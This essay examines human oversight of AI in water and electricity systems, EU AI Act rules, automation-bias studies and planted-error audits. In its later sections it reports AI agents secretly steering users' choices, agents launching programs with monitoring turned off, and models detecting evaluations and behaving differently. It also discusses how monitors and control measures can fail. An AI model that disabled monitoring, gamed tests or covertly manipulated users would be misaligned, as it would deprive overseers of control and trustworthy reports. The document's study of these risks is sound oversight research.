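NESO has a more ambitious plan for Great Britain. It is working with Tapestry, an energy project at Google's parent company Alphabet, on a dispatch program called the Grand Optimiser. The work is at the design stage and includes a system plan, a development timetable and a mock-up of the screens. An independent review for the British government, led by Yu (2025) and published in September 2026, recommends faster use of proven AI in electricity networks and clear governance as systems become more autonomous.

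### How a learned release policy differs from a rule curve

Anyone can read a rule curve off a chart, but a water manager who receives a finished reinforcement-learning policy sees only a recommended release. The policy is a program that calculates the release from figures such as current storage and inflow. Nobody writes the steps of that calculation. During training, the program tries different releases in a simulated reservoir, receives a score for the results, and adjusts itself to earn a higher total score over time. Its designers decide what earns points, so the balance between flood damage and lost water, *c* and *v* in the earlier example, is built into the score.

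*Fill-and-Spill* (Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi, 2024) tested four methods on a model of Folsom Reservoir in California. Each trains two neural networks, one to choose the release and another to judge the choice. The researchers kept a simplified version of the rule curve as a limit on storage. In the wet season, the curve reserves up to about 575,000 of the reservoir's 966,000 acre-feet for floods. A manager could therefore check that the policy respected the curve, but would have trouble checking whether it chose good releases when storage was below that limit.

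Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi found that two of the approaches met the reservoir's demands reliably. Their model uses monthly steps, so this is evidence about water supply more than about floods. In the imaginary reservoir used earlier, a storm brings 15 units a day for two days. If the river brings 1 unit a day for the rest of the month, the monthly average is just under 2 units a day, well below the safe release of 5. A monthly model would show no flood, even though a reservoir that stood at 68 when the storm began would have had 8 units too many.

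### When AI in water and electricity supply is high-risk

The AI Act came into force in August 2024, and most of its detailed requirements apply only to high-risk systems. These include AI intended as a safety component in running the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A dam that stores drinking water is clearly part of the water supply, but one that only holds back floods might not be.

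The EU narrowed the meaning of "safety component" in July 2026. Under the new wording, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for aspects unrelated to safety, such as improving performance or convenience, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

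The European Commission (2026) had already issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, the draft also requires the organisation using the system to be one that its government has designated as a "critical entity". The same program could therefore be high-risk at a large water company and unregulated at a small one. The European Commission's web page *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of where the draft draws the line.

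| AI system | Draft classification |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking water network | High-risk |
| Prediction of sewage overflows that affect drinking water | High-risk |
| Detection of anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdowns | High-risk |
| Detection of anomalies for a grid operator to check | Not high-risk |
| Forecast of electricity demand | Not high-risk |
| Forecast of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | Not high-risk |
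| Warning to the control room that an outage is likely | Not high-risk |

The third and fourth rows could describe the same product. A program that flags unusual readings for a dispatcher supports decisions about grid stability and also gives the dispatcher something to check. Two lawyers could classify it differently, much as two engineers at Wivenhoe could read "predicted" differently. The final guidelines should remove the overlap.

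The Commission's reasoning about outage warnings also has a gap, because it barely addresses faults that the tool misses. The Commission points out that a false warning does not create an outage and that the grid can operate safely without the tool. That may be true on the day a grid company installs it, but after three years in which the tool has caught every fault, dispatchers may have stopped looking for faults themselves.

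The imbalance forecast is harder still to classify. The Commission accepts that a malfunction could affect grid stability and so disrupt the electricity supply, but sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. If a forecast is 1,000 MW too low and nobody corrects it with load bias, the software will schedule 1,000 MW too little, and reserves will have to cover the gap, as they can on a normal day. Whether a forecasting failure "would endanger health and safety" under the amended law may depend on how large those reserves are.

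### Dates after the 2026 amendments

The same amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets these dates:

- 2 December 2027: the requirements begin for AI in critical infrastructure, instead of in August 2026.
- 2 August 2028: they begin for AI in certain regulated products.
- 2 August 2030: high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply, even if they were already in use.

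Other systems already in use when the rules begin are exempt unless their designs change significantly. A private power company that introduces a high-risk system in November 2027 may never have to meet the requirements if it leaves the design alone, while a competitor that introduces a newly built one in January 2028 must meet them immediately. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding equipment that works, but it also rewards them for keeping old designs, which can stay in use for a long time, as the Army Corps's manuals show.

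A company that follows an official harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, had appeared by then. Companies therefore have to judge what counts as adequate human oversight from little more than the Act's general wording.

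### Article 14, clause by clause

Article 14 mainly addresses the provider, usually the company that develops the system. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) to take, or do both. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, lists what overseers must be able to do "as appropriate and proportionate".

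Overseers must be able to understand an AI system's relevant capacities and limitations, monitor it for anomalies, and interpret its output correctly. This does not require a dispatcher to redo the calculation. For a release policy like the one for Folsom, a useful explanation for the water manager would be that its designers trained it on monthly flows and that it has never handled a two-day storm.

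The provider must enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust automated output too much. A provider could try to do this with an on-screen warning, but a dispatcher who has seen it 5,000 times will probably have stopped noticing it. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a provider cannot decide whether a grid company leaves one tired person to review every recommendation at four in the morning.

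Overseers must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. Gate operators at Alamo Dam have far less discretion. The power to reverse an output is also less useful to a dam operator, who cannot put released water back in the reservoir, than to a bank that has mistakenly refused a loan.

Overseers must be able to intervene or halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar. On a grid, electricity keeps flowing after the software stops. If a PJM dispatcher doesn't approve a new dispatch case, plants keep following their previous instructions, which may be safe for five minutes but not for an hour in which demand rises by several thousand megawatts. A software provider that knows little about a dam could not write a fallback like Alamo's printed chart, so the deployer must also help define the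 safe state.

Article 14 also requires two people to separately confirm a match before a deployer acts on it, but only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. The article does not require a second person to confirm a reservoir release, even one that would flood a town.

### What the Act leaves to the employer

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and ensure that any input data they control is relevant and representative. Together, the two articles cover some of the five conditions better than others.

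| Condition | What the Act requires | What the employer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Information | A system that overseers can understand and monitor, and competent, trained people | How much practice they get, and what other readings they see |
| Time | Nothing specific | Staffing, workload, and how soon a recommendation takes effect |
| Authority | People with the "necessary" authority | Which decisions it covers, and when a manager must agree |
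| Means | A way to override and stop the system | Whether the manual alternative still works |
| Freedom from penalty | Nothing specific | Discipline, promotion and performance targets |

A court could find further requirements in the general wording. If a dispatcher had ten seconds to review 500 instructions, a lawyer could argue that nobody could "effectively" oversee the system, or that the employer had not provided the necessary support. But Article 26 also leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, and an employer could cite that to defend having few staff on a night shift.

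Freedom from penalty has even less protection. A grid company could buy a system with a clear display and a working override, train its dispatchers to use it, and then count every override against them at their annual review. Neither article expressly forbids this. National employment law might protect a dispatcher who was dismissed, but would be less help to one quietly passed over for promotion.

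The requirement for competent people may also do more to increase paperwork than competence. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that companies often point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough to document their human oversight. A chart shows who is responsible, but it cannot show whether that person's control is effective or only nominal.

Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. About a year after the flood at Wivenhoe, a newspaper drew attention to documents that contradicted the engineers' account. An organisation that kept its logs only for the minimum period would have deleted them by then, unless another law or an inquiry had required it to keep them. Even complete logs would not distinguish Ruth from Tom, since both accepted every recommendation.

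The Act's separate AI literacy requirement, which covers staff who use any AI system, became weaker in 2026. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The duty to assign competent, trained overseers to high-risk systems remains.

### Guidance in North America

North American dispatchers work under more specific rules about operator qualifications and fewer rules about AI. NERC's certification and training standards apply whether or not the control room software learns from data. They come closer than Article 14 to requiring the knowledge that Bainbridge thought only practice could maintain, but they do not require software suppliers to explain a model's limits.

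In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which advises organisations that run physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and switches. The agencies ask these organisations to understand the risks of AI, consider whether a particular use justifies those risks, set up governance and testing, and keep human oversight and ways to fail safely. They also advise against relying on large language models for safety decisions. This advice is not legally binding, but it sets a firmer limit than anything in Article 14, which regulates how people oversee a high-risk system and not whether the system should be used for the task.

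### Whether human review works

Laws that rely on human review assume that reviewers catch mistakes. Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, challenged this assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Green examined 41 policies, and the evidence suggested that people could not perform the oversight the policies required. Green found that the policies therefore helped to legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency could point to the human reviewer instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm.

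Arithmetic supports the first half of this argument. Suppose a system makes 10 bad recommendations in every 1,000 and a reviewer catches 40 per cent of them, so six get through. A system that makes only 5 would let fewer through with no reviewer at all. A company that spends its whole safety budget on reviewers may therefore do worse than one that improves the software, though a company that can afford both should probably do both.

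Recent experiments give reason to doubt that reviewers catch most errors. In the 2026 study of programmers described earlier, participants missed more than half of the planted defects, although they could have inspected the code further.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that bears more directly on the clause about over-reliance. The participants were 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For a randomly chosen half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Those doctors scored about 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others.

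These doctors had the kind of training that should make people aware of over-reliance, and bad advice still misled them. The trial suggests that awareness alone is a weak safeguard, and that a provider who meets this clause may not have made the overseer any better at spotting errors. It does not show that the training was useless, because every participant had received it and untrained doctors might have done worse.

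Neither experiment involved dispatchers or water managers, and there is reason to expect different results from them. A dispatcher can compare a recommendation with measured flows and see within minutes whether frequency recovers, while a doctor reading a written case gets no such feedback. But a dispatcher also reviews far more recommendations, nearly all of them good, and Bainbridge's evidence on vigilance suggests that this makes the rare bad one harder to catch.

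The Act partly answers Green's criticism because it does not rely on human review alone. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that high-risk systems must also meet requirements on risk management, data, record keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A provider therefore cannot lawfully sell an inaccurate high-risk system just because a person can stop it. Article 14 gives human overseers a particular role in dealing with the risks that remain after the other requirements are met.

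Green's criticism applies better to the systems the draft guidelines leave out. One of the Commission's reasons for treating an outage warning as low-risk is that the tool does not act by itself and only gives the control room more options. Its example of anomaly detection relies on a human operator to check the results. In both cases, the operator's presence helps exempt the system from the high-risk rules, including the one that requires the provider to enable that operator to understand it. If the tool then misses a failing line, the grid company can point out that a dispatcher was responsible for checking, although Article 14 required nobody to make that check possible.

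## Designing AI oversight that gives the overseer real control

Experience with dams and grids suggests how an employer can make an overseer's check possible. The argument has four steps:

1. Formal authority over a decision does not ensure influence over it.
2. Influence depends on information, time, authority, means and freedom from penalty.
3. People who oversee AI systems often lack some of these.
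4. Organisations should therefore design and test oversight condition by condition.

### Testing the argument

The emergencies in Ohio, Texas and Spain support the first step, because operators in all three had authority but were short of information, time or means. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as a web browser. In one trial, people made the final choice, but 86 per cent of the time they chose the option their agent had secret instructions to favour.

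Some of those people might have chosen the same option anyway, so the figure probably overstates the agents' influence. Unused authority may also matter, since developers may take more care if somebody can refuse their product. These are good reasons to keep formal authority, but they don't show that it is enough. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97 per cent of its requests to take a single action but reject 39 per cent of the plans it proposes, although they have the same authority in both cases. The gap must exist partly because most single actions are routine, but Anthropic suspects that many users also approve them by reflex.

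The second step is easier to dispute, because other researchers have different lists. Passi and Singh, who did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, list knowledge, observation, control and timely intervention in *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026). *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) includes self-control, as Sterz and colleagues do. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) raises Bainbridge's concern about fading skills. An employer who tests an overseer's skill only at hiring would miss the decline.

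The five conditions are therefore not sufficient. Nor is each one strictly necessary, since a brave overseer may act without protection from punishment. It is safer to claim that a weakness in any of them lowers the chance of a successful intervention:

chance of success = recognises the problem × decides in time × may act × can act × dares to act

Each factor is the probability of that step, given that the earlier ones succeeded. If the first four are 0.9 and the last is 0.2, the chance of success is about 13 per cent. Making the first four perfect raises it only to 20 per cent, while doubling the last to 0.4 raises it to 26 per cent. An employer whose workers are frightened would therefore gain little from better screens.

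An Anthropic experiment bears on the third step. The company paid for a coding study with 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

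This result does not fit the five conditions neatly. The testers could have refused, but they seem to have lacked attention, like Tom once he had stopped looking. An employer can affect attention only indirectly, for example by asking for fewer approvals. The testers also had less to lose than programmers working on their own projects.

Pistillo and colleagues calculate that people review less than 0.01 per cent of what agents do inside two leading AI companies. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50. In an incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The agent's run continued for another two and a half hours, and faster detection could have saved at most 15 minutes.

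Programmers and AI companies may not be typical. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, argues that people can oversee a narrow tool with a known accuracy because they need only judge whether its score makes sense in context. A general-purpose system takes over the analysis the person would have used to judge it. The third step is therefore more convincing for agents than for a program that only forecasts electricity demand.

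Even if all three premises are true, the fourth step needs more support. An organisation could remove the overseer instead, or turn the five conditions into another form to fill in. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* contrasts cheap checklists, which may not show whether oversight works, with experiments, which can but take money and expertise. It is easy to tick "there is a stop button" on a checklist, but as Passi and Singh point out, a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell when to press it. A better approach is to measure whether overseers catch errors, then use the five conditions to find out why they miss some.

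### Limits, discretion and trials

People can set limits and let software choose within them, as NESO plans to do for congested power lines. A company might let an agent read any file but change only those in one folder, and spend at most £200 a day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends such bounded permissions because nobody can review every action. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control, which people can exercise beforehand or in real time, from oversight. In their terms, a spending limit set beforehand is a form of control even when nobody is watching the agent.

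Claude Code already has a few absolute limits. For example, its automatic check should never approve sending a company's secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do that has to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves. Limits can be wrong, so somebody should regularly compare them with what the agent needed and what damage it could have done.

Overseers also need discretion with a stated limit, like the 11,650 acre-feet that managers may hold at Lake Mendocino. A benefits office could let a caseworker overturn any AI refusal of a claim worth up to £5,000 without asking a manager. The caseworker would then know that they can make a £3,000 correction, and the office would know how much a poor decision could cost. The limit should depend on how easily the office can correct a mistake.

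Before changing a rule, an organisation can run a trial, as the water agency did with a simulated Lake Mendocino. To test a new AI model, the company runs it alongside the old one for a month, acts only on the old one's recommendations, and records where the two differ. If they disagree on 40 of 10,000 decisions, a reviewer can study all 40 carefully. When both models make the same error, it won't be among the 40, so the reviewer should also check some decisions on which they agree.

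### Alarms, review time and logs

In 2003, FirstEnergy's operators took the absence of alarms to mean that all was well, so the failure of an AI monitor should itself trigger an alert. The monitor could send a signal every minute to a separate computer, which would alert staff and pause the agents if the signal stopped. Pistillo and colleagues mention that OpenAI's agents have launched programs with monitoring turned off, so agents should have no access to the second computer. The signal shows only that the monitor is running, so staff could also give it a known bad action every hour to check that it still detects bad actions.

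Reviewers should have enough time for the decision they are making. PJM's dispatchers have two minutes, which may be enough when new cases arrive every five minutes but would be far too little for an irreversible choice. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that sends a reviewer five requests a day with one that sends 500. In an eight-hour shift, the first reviewer can spend 96 minutes on each request and the second less than one. Reviewers may also have other work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that a user has to pursue their own goal while checking the agent's accuracy, judging its safety and foreseeing side effects.

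*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Microsoft's argument that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers. This saves reviewers' attention but lets software decide what they see. Reviewers should therefore also receive a small random sample of the actions the software classified as safe. The *Singapore Consensus* warns of attacks designed to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

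Oversight needs a separate rule for sudden surges in flags. If an incident produces 5,000 flags and staff review 50 a week, reviewing them all would take 100 weeks. Staff would no doubt work faster in an emergency, but the agents could keep acting in the meantime. To prevent this, a company could pause the agents whenever more flags are waiting than the reviewers on duty can read in an hour.

Overseers should log a reason for each override and keep it as short as the entry suggested for Wivenhoe, for example "Refused: the invoice is for a supplier we dropped in March". Auditors should also ask for reasons for a few randomly chosen acceptances, because if only overrides need a reason, overseers will learn that agreeing is less work.

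### Protection and liability

The investigators of the 2003 blackout wanted to protect operators who cut power under approved guidelines, and AI overseers need similar protection when they intervene in good faith. An employer could promise not to penalize anyone for stopping a system within their stated discretion if they recorded an honest reason, even if the stop proved unnecessary. The promise would not cover recklessness or sabotage. Performance targets also have to allow for such stops. Gaube and colleagues say that productivity targets that reward quick acceptance undermine oversight, and a reviewer who must clear 60 cases an hour loses pay or standing by stopping to investigate one.

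Liability should fall on whoever could have changed the outcome. The litigation over the 2021 Texas blackouts suggests how to divide it, because a company ordered to cut power could still choose which customers to cut off. A developer should pay if its AI system has a defect that no user could detect, and an employer should pay if it gives a reviewer 500 decisions an hour. An overseer who ignored a clear warning despite having time to act also has some responsibility, though the employer would normally pay the victim. Passi and Singh similarly want developers and employers to share responsibility for oversight instead of leaving it to the user.

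This principle is hard to apply when several organisations could each have prevented the harm and each has its own defence, as in Texas. One solution is to let the victim claim the full amount from the employer that used the system, and let the employer recover a share from the developer. That would burden small employers, who may need insurance, but the victim would know whom to sue.

### An audit with planted errors

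*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that agents can outpace their reviewers long before anything visibly fails. An employer therefore needs to test whether its overseers have real control before an accident happens. It can plant errors and count how many the overseers catch. Other industries already do this. According to Pistillo and colleagues, American airport security projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' live X-ray displays. Clinical laboratories must process samples whose results inspectors know but staff do not.

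Suppose Amir reviews 1,000 recommendations from an AI system over several weeks. An auditor has planted errors in 20 of them and made sure that accepting those 20 would have no effect. Amir rejects 30 recommendations, including 12 of the 20 with planted errors.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Sound recommendations | 18 | 962 | 980 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

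share of errors caught = 12 ÷ 20 = 60 per cent

share of sound recommendations rejected = 18 ÷ 980 = about 1.8 per cent

Amir's overall rejection rate, 3 per cent, shows neither result. A reviewer would have the same rate after rejecting 30 sound recommendations and missing all 20 errors, or after catching all 20 errors and rejecting 10 sound recommendations. Claude Code's users also reject 3 per cent of permission requests, yet the testers in Anthropic's study caught only 14 per cent of the dangerous commands.

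An auditor needs both shares, because Amir could catch every error by rejecting everything. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30, but Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best system may have reviewed carefully or may have objected to nearly everything.

The two shares also help to show whether Amir's work is worth its cost. Let *H* be the harm from an error that gets through and *R* the cost of rejecting a sound recommendation. Leaving aside Amir's pay, the reviews are worthwhile when

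12 × *H* > 18 × *R*

so an error has to do more than 1.5 times as much harm as a wrong rejection. But the auditor may have planted more errors than the system makes by itself. If only 2 in 1,000 real recommendations are bad, and Amir's two rates stay the same, he would catch 1.2 and wrongly reject about 18.3. Each error would then have to do about 15 times as much harm.

The auditor should diagnose Amir's eight misses by comparing the conditions in which they occurred. Suppose the evidence for 10 of the errors was on Amir's main screen and the evidence for the other 10 was in a separate database. If he caught 9 of the first group and 3 of the second, he can recognise errors but the information is in the wrong place. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), an experiment with AI overseers, always shows the overseer the evidence that exposes an error, so a miss there cannot be due to missing information.

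The auditor should also record whether Amir opened the database. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), which used AI models as reviewers, all 20 reviews that looked up a line exposing a wrong figure corrected it, and all 16 wrong figures that got through came from reviews that never looked at such a line. When the researchers told reviewers that 3 per cent of drafts were faulty, 29 of 40 reviews looked nothing up. When they gave the true share, 30 per cent, every review checked something. If people behave similarly, telling an overseer that the system is almost always right could reduce the checking that catches errors.

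Other conditions need other tests:

- Time: give Amir twice as long for half the recommendations, and spread the planted errors across the shift to see whether he misses more near the end.
- Means: follow his rejections to check that they really stop the action. A rejection that arrives after the payment has gone out changes nothing.
- Authority: include errors just inside and just outside his stated discretion, and see whether he knows which he may correct alone.
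- Freedom from penalty: look at what happened to the pay and promotion of people who rejected recommendations. Planted errors are a poor test of courage, because Amir has little to fear from rejecting something that the auditor put there.

The errors should include omissions as well as false statements. The seven errors that none of Litvak's systems caught were all information he had deleted from the papers. Human reviewers may not share this weakness. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which doctors reviewing AI-drafted messages to patients caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors, whether omissions or mistakes.

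Amir's 60 per cent is also imprecise because it is based on only 20 planted errors. A standard 95 per cent range for his true rate runs from about 39 to 78 per cent. If he had caught 60 out of 100, the range would be about 50 to 69 per cent. An expert should also re-examine the 18 supposedly sound recommendations that Amir rejected, because some may contain the AI system's own errors.

The result probably overstates how well the overseer catches errors. Pistillo and colleagues note that people behave differently when they suspect a test, and people also tend to miss rare errors more often than common ones. The audit is most useful for comparing two screens or two staffing levels under the same test.

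### When removing the human is safer

Anthropic's study is also evidence for the opposing view, that a company should sometimes certify the system and take the person out. Anthropic ran its automatic check on the same 1,053 dangerous commands and it blocked 937, or 89 per cent. Its published totals give the full comparison:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
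| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring both to approve would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the automatic check alone, and somebody would have had to read every request. Human review has other drawbacks. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude's working sessions inside the company spend around 80 per cent of their time waiting for a person. People also reject sound recommendations, as Amir did 18 times. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) notes that overseers of a highly accurate system may feel useless because they have so little to contribute.

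Grid companies accepted this reasoning long ago for governors and protective relays, which act too fast for anyone to approve each action. Gaube and colleagues concede that real-time human oversight may be infeasible when many AI agents interact, and that such systems may need guardrails before deployment.

The case is weaker than it looks from the headline numbers. Anthropic sells the product and benefits when users let it run for longer. Its account of the study omits how many safe commands the automatic check blocked, which is half of the audit described above. Among real sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the automatic check. But users chose their own settings, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

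An outside group, Apollo Research, also attacked the automatic check with artificial examples. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent. This was much better than the testers' result on their single command, though the examples were different.

Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems. This is consistent with the 13.6 per cent result, because a person who examines three important changes a day is in a very different position from one who has just approved 50 routine commands. The product also asks for manual approval after its automatic check has blocked three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, so the person sees cases in which something has gone wrong instead of many harmless ones.

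It is therefore reasonable to stop having people review individual actions when an automatic check has outperformed them in a fair test, including on false alarms, and a missed error would do limited damage. People can still set the limits and review the plan, where Claude Code's users object far more often than they do to individual actions. Someone also has to examine the system's overall record over weeks or months to notice a slow decline that no single decision would reveal.

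### Where the comparison with dams and grids fails

Anyone can check a published rule curve by hand, and a second program can check SCED's answer. But nobody has a formula for the correct hiring recommendation, or a complete account of how a language model arrived at the one it gave. The information condition is therefore harder to meet for such a model, and a longer explanation may not help if it doesn't describe what the model did.

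Lake Mendocino's flood schedule stayed the same for decades, long enough for managers to learn its faults. A company may replace an AI model within months, and its overseers then have to learn a new set of mistakes. Amir's 60 per cent applies to one model, one screen and one person. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* leaves open how often to repeat such tests, including whether to repeat them after every update or change of staff. Because repeating the whole audit each time would be expensive, a company could run a short version after each update, and the full one when the short version gives a clearly different result or the system takes on a new kind of decision.

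AI oversight also has to cover far more activity than dam operation does. A dam operator may make a handful of gate changes in a day, while in August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. NESO's control room is a closer comparison, since its dispatchers take more than 200,000 actions a month, but they work with a known set of plants and batteries and a few kinds of instruction. An agent with a web browser can do things nobody anticipated, which makes it harder to write limits that cover everything.

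The least familiar problem is that an AI system may behave differently when it is being tested. Inspecting a floodgate does not change how it works, although a gate that passes can still jam in a storm. AI models increasingly detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish ordinary models from one that researchers had deliberately trained to pursue the wrong goals.

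This weakens the case for certifying a system and removing its overseer, because good behaviour in tests may not continue in use. It also limits what a planted-error audit can establish. The audit measures how well Amir catches errors an auditor thought of, and a system trying to mislead him might choose different ones. A company would need separate evidence about the system, such as a close investigation of a random sample of its real actions by people who did not rely on the system's own account of them.
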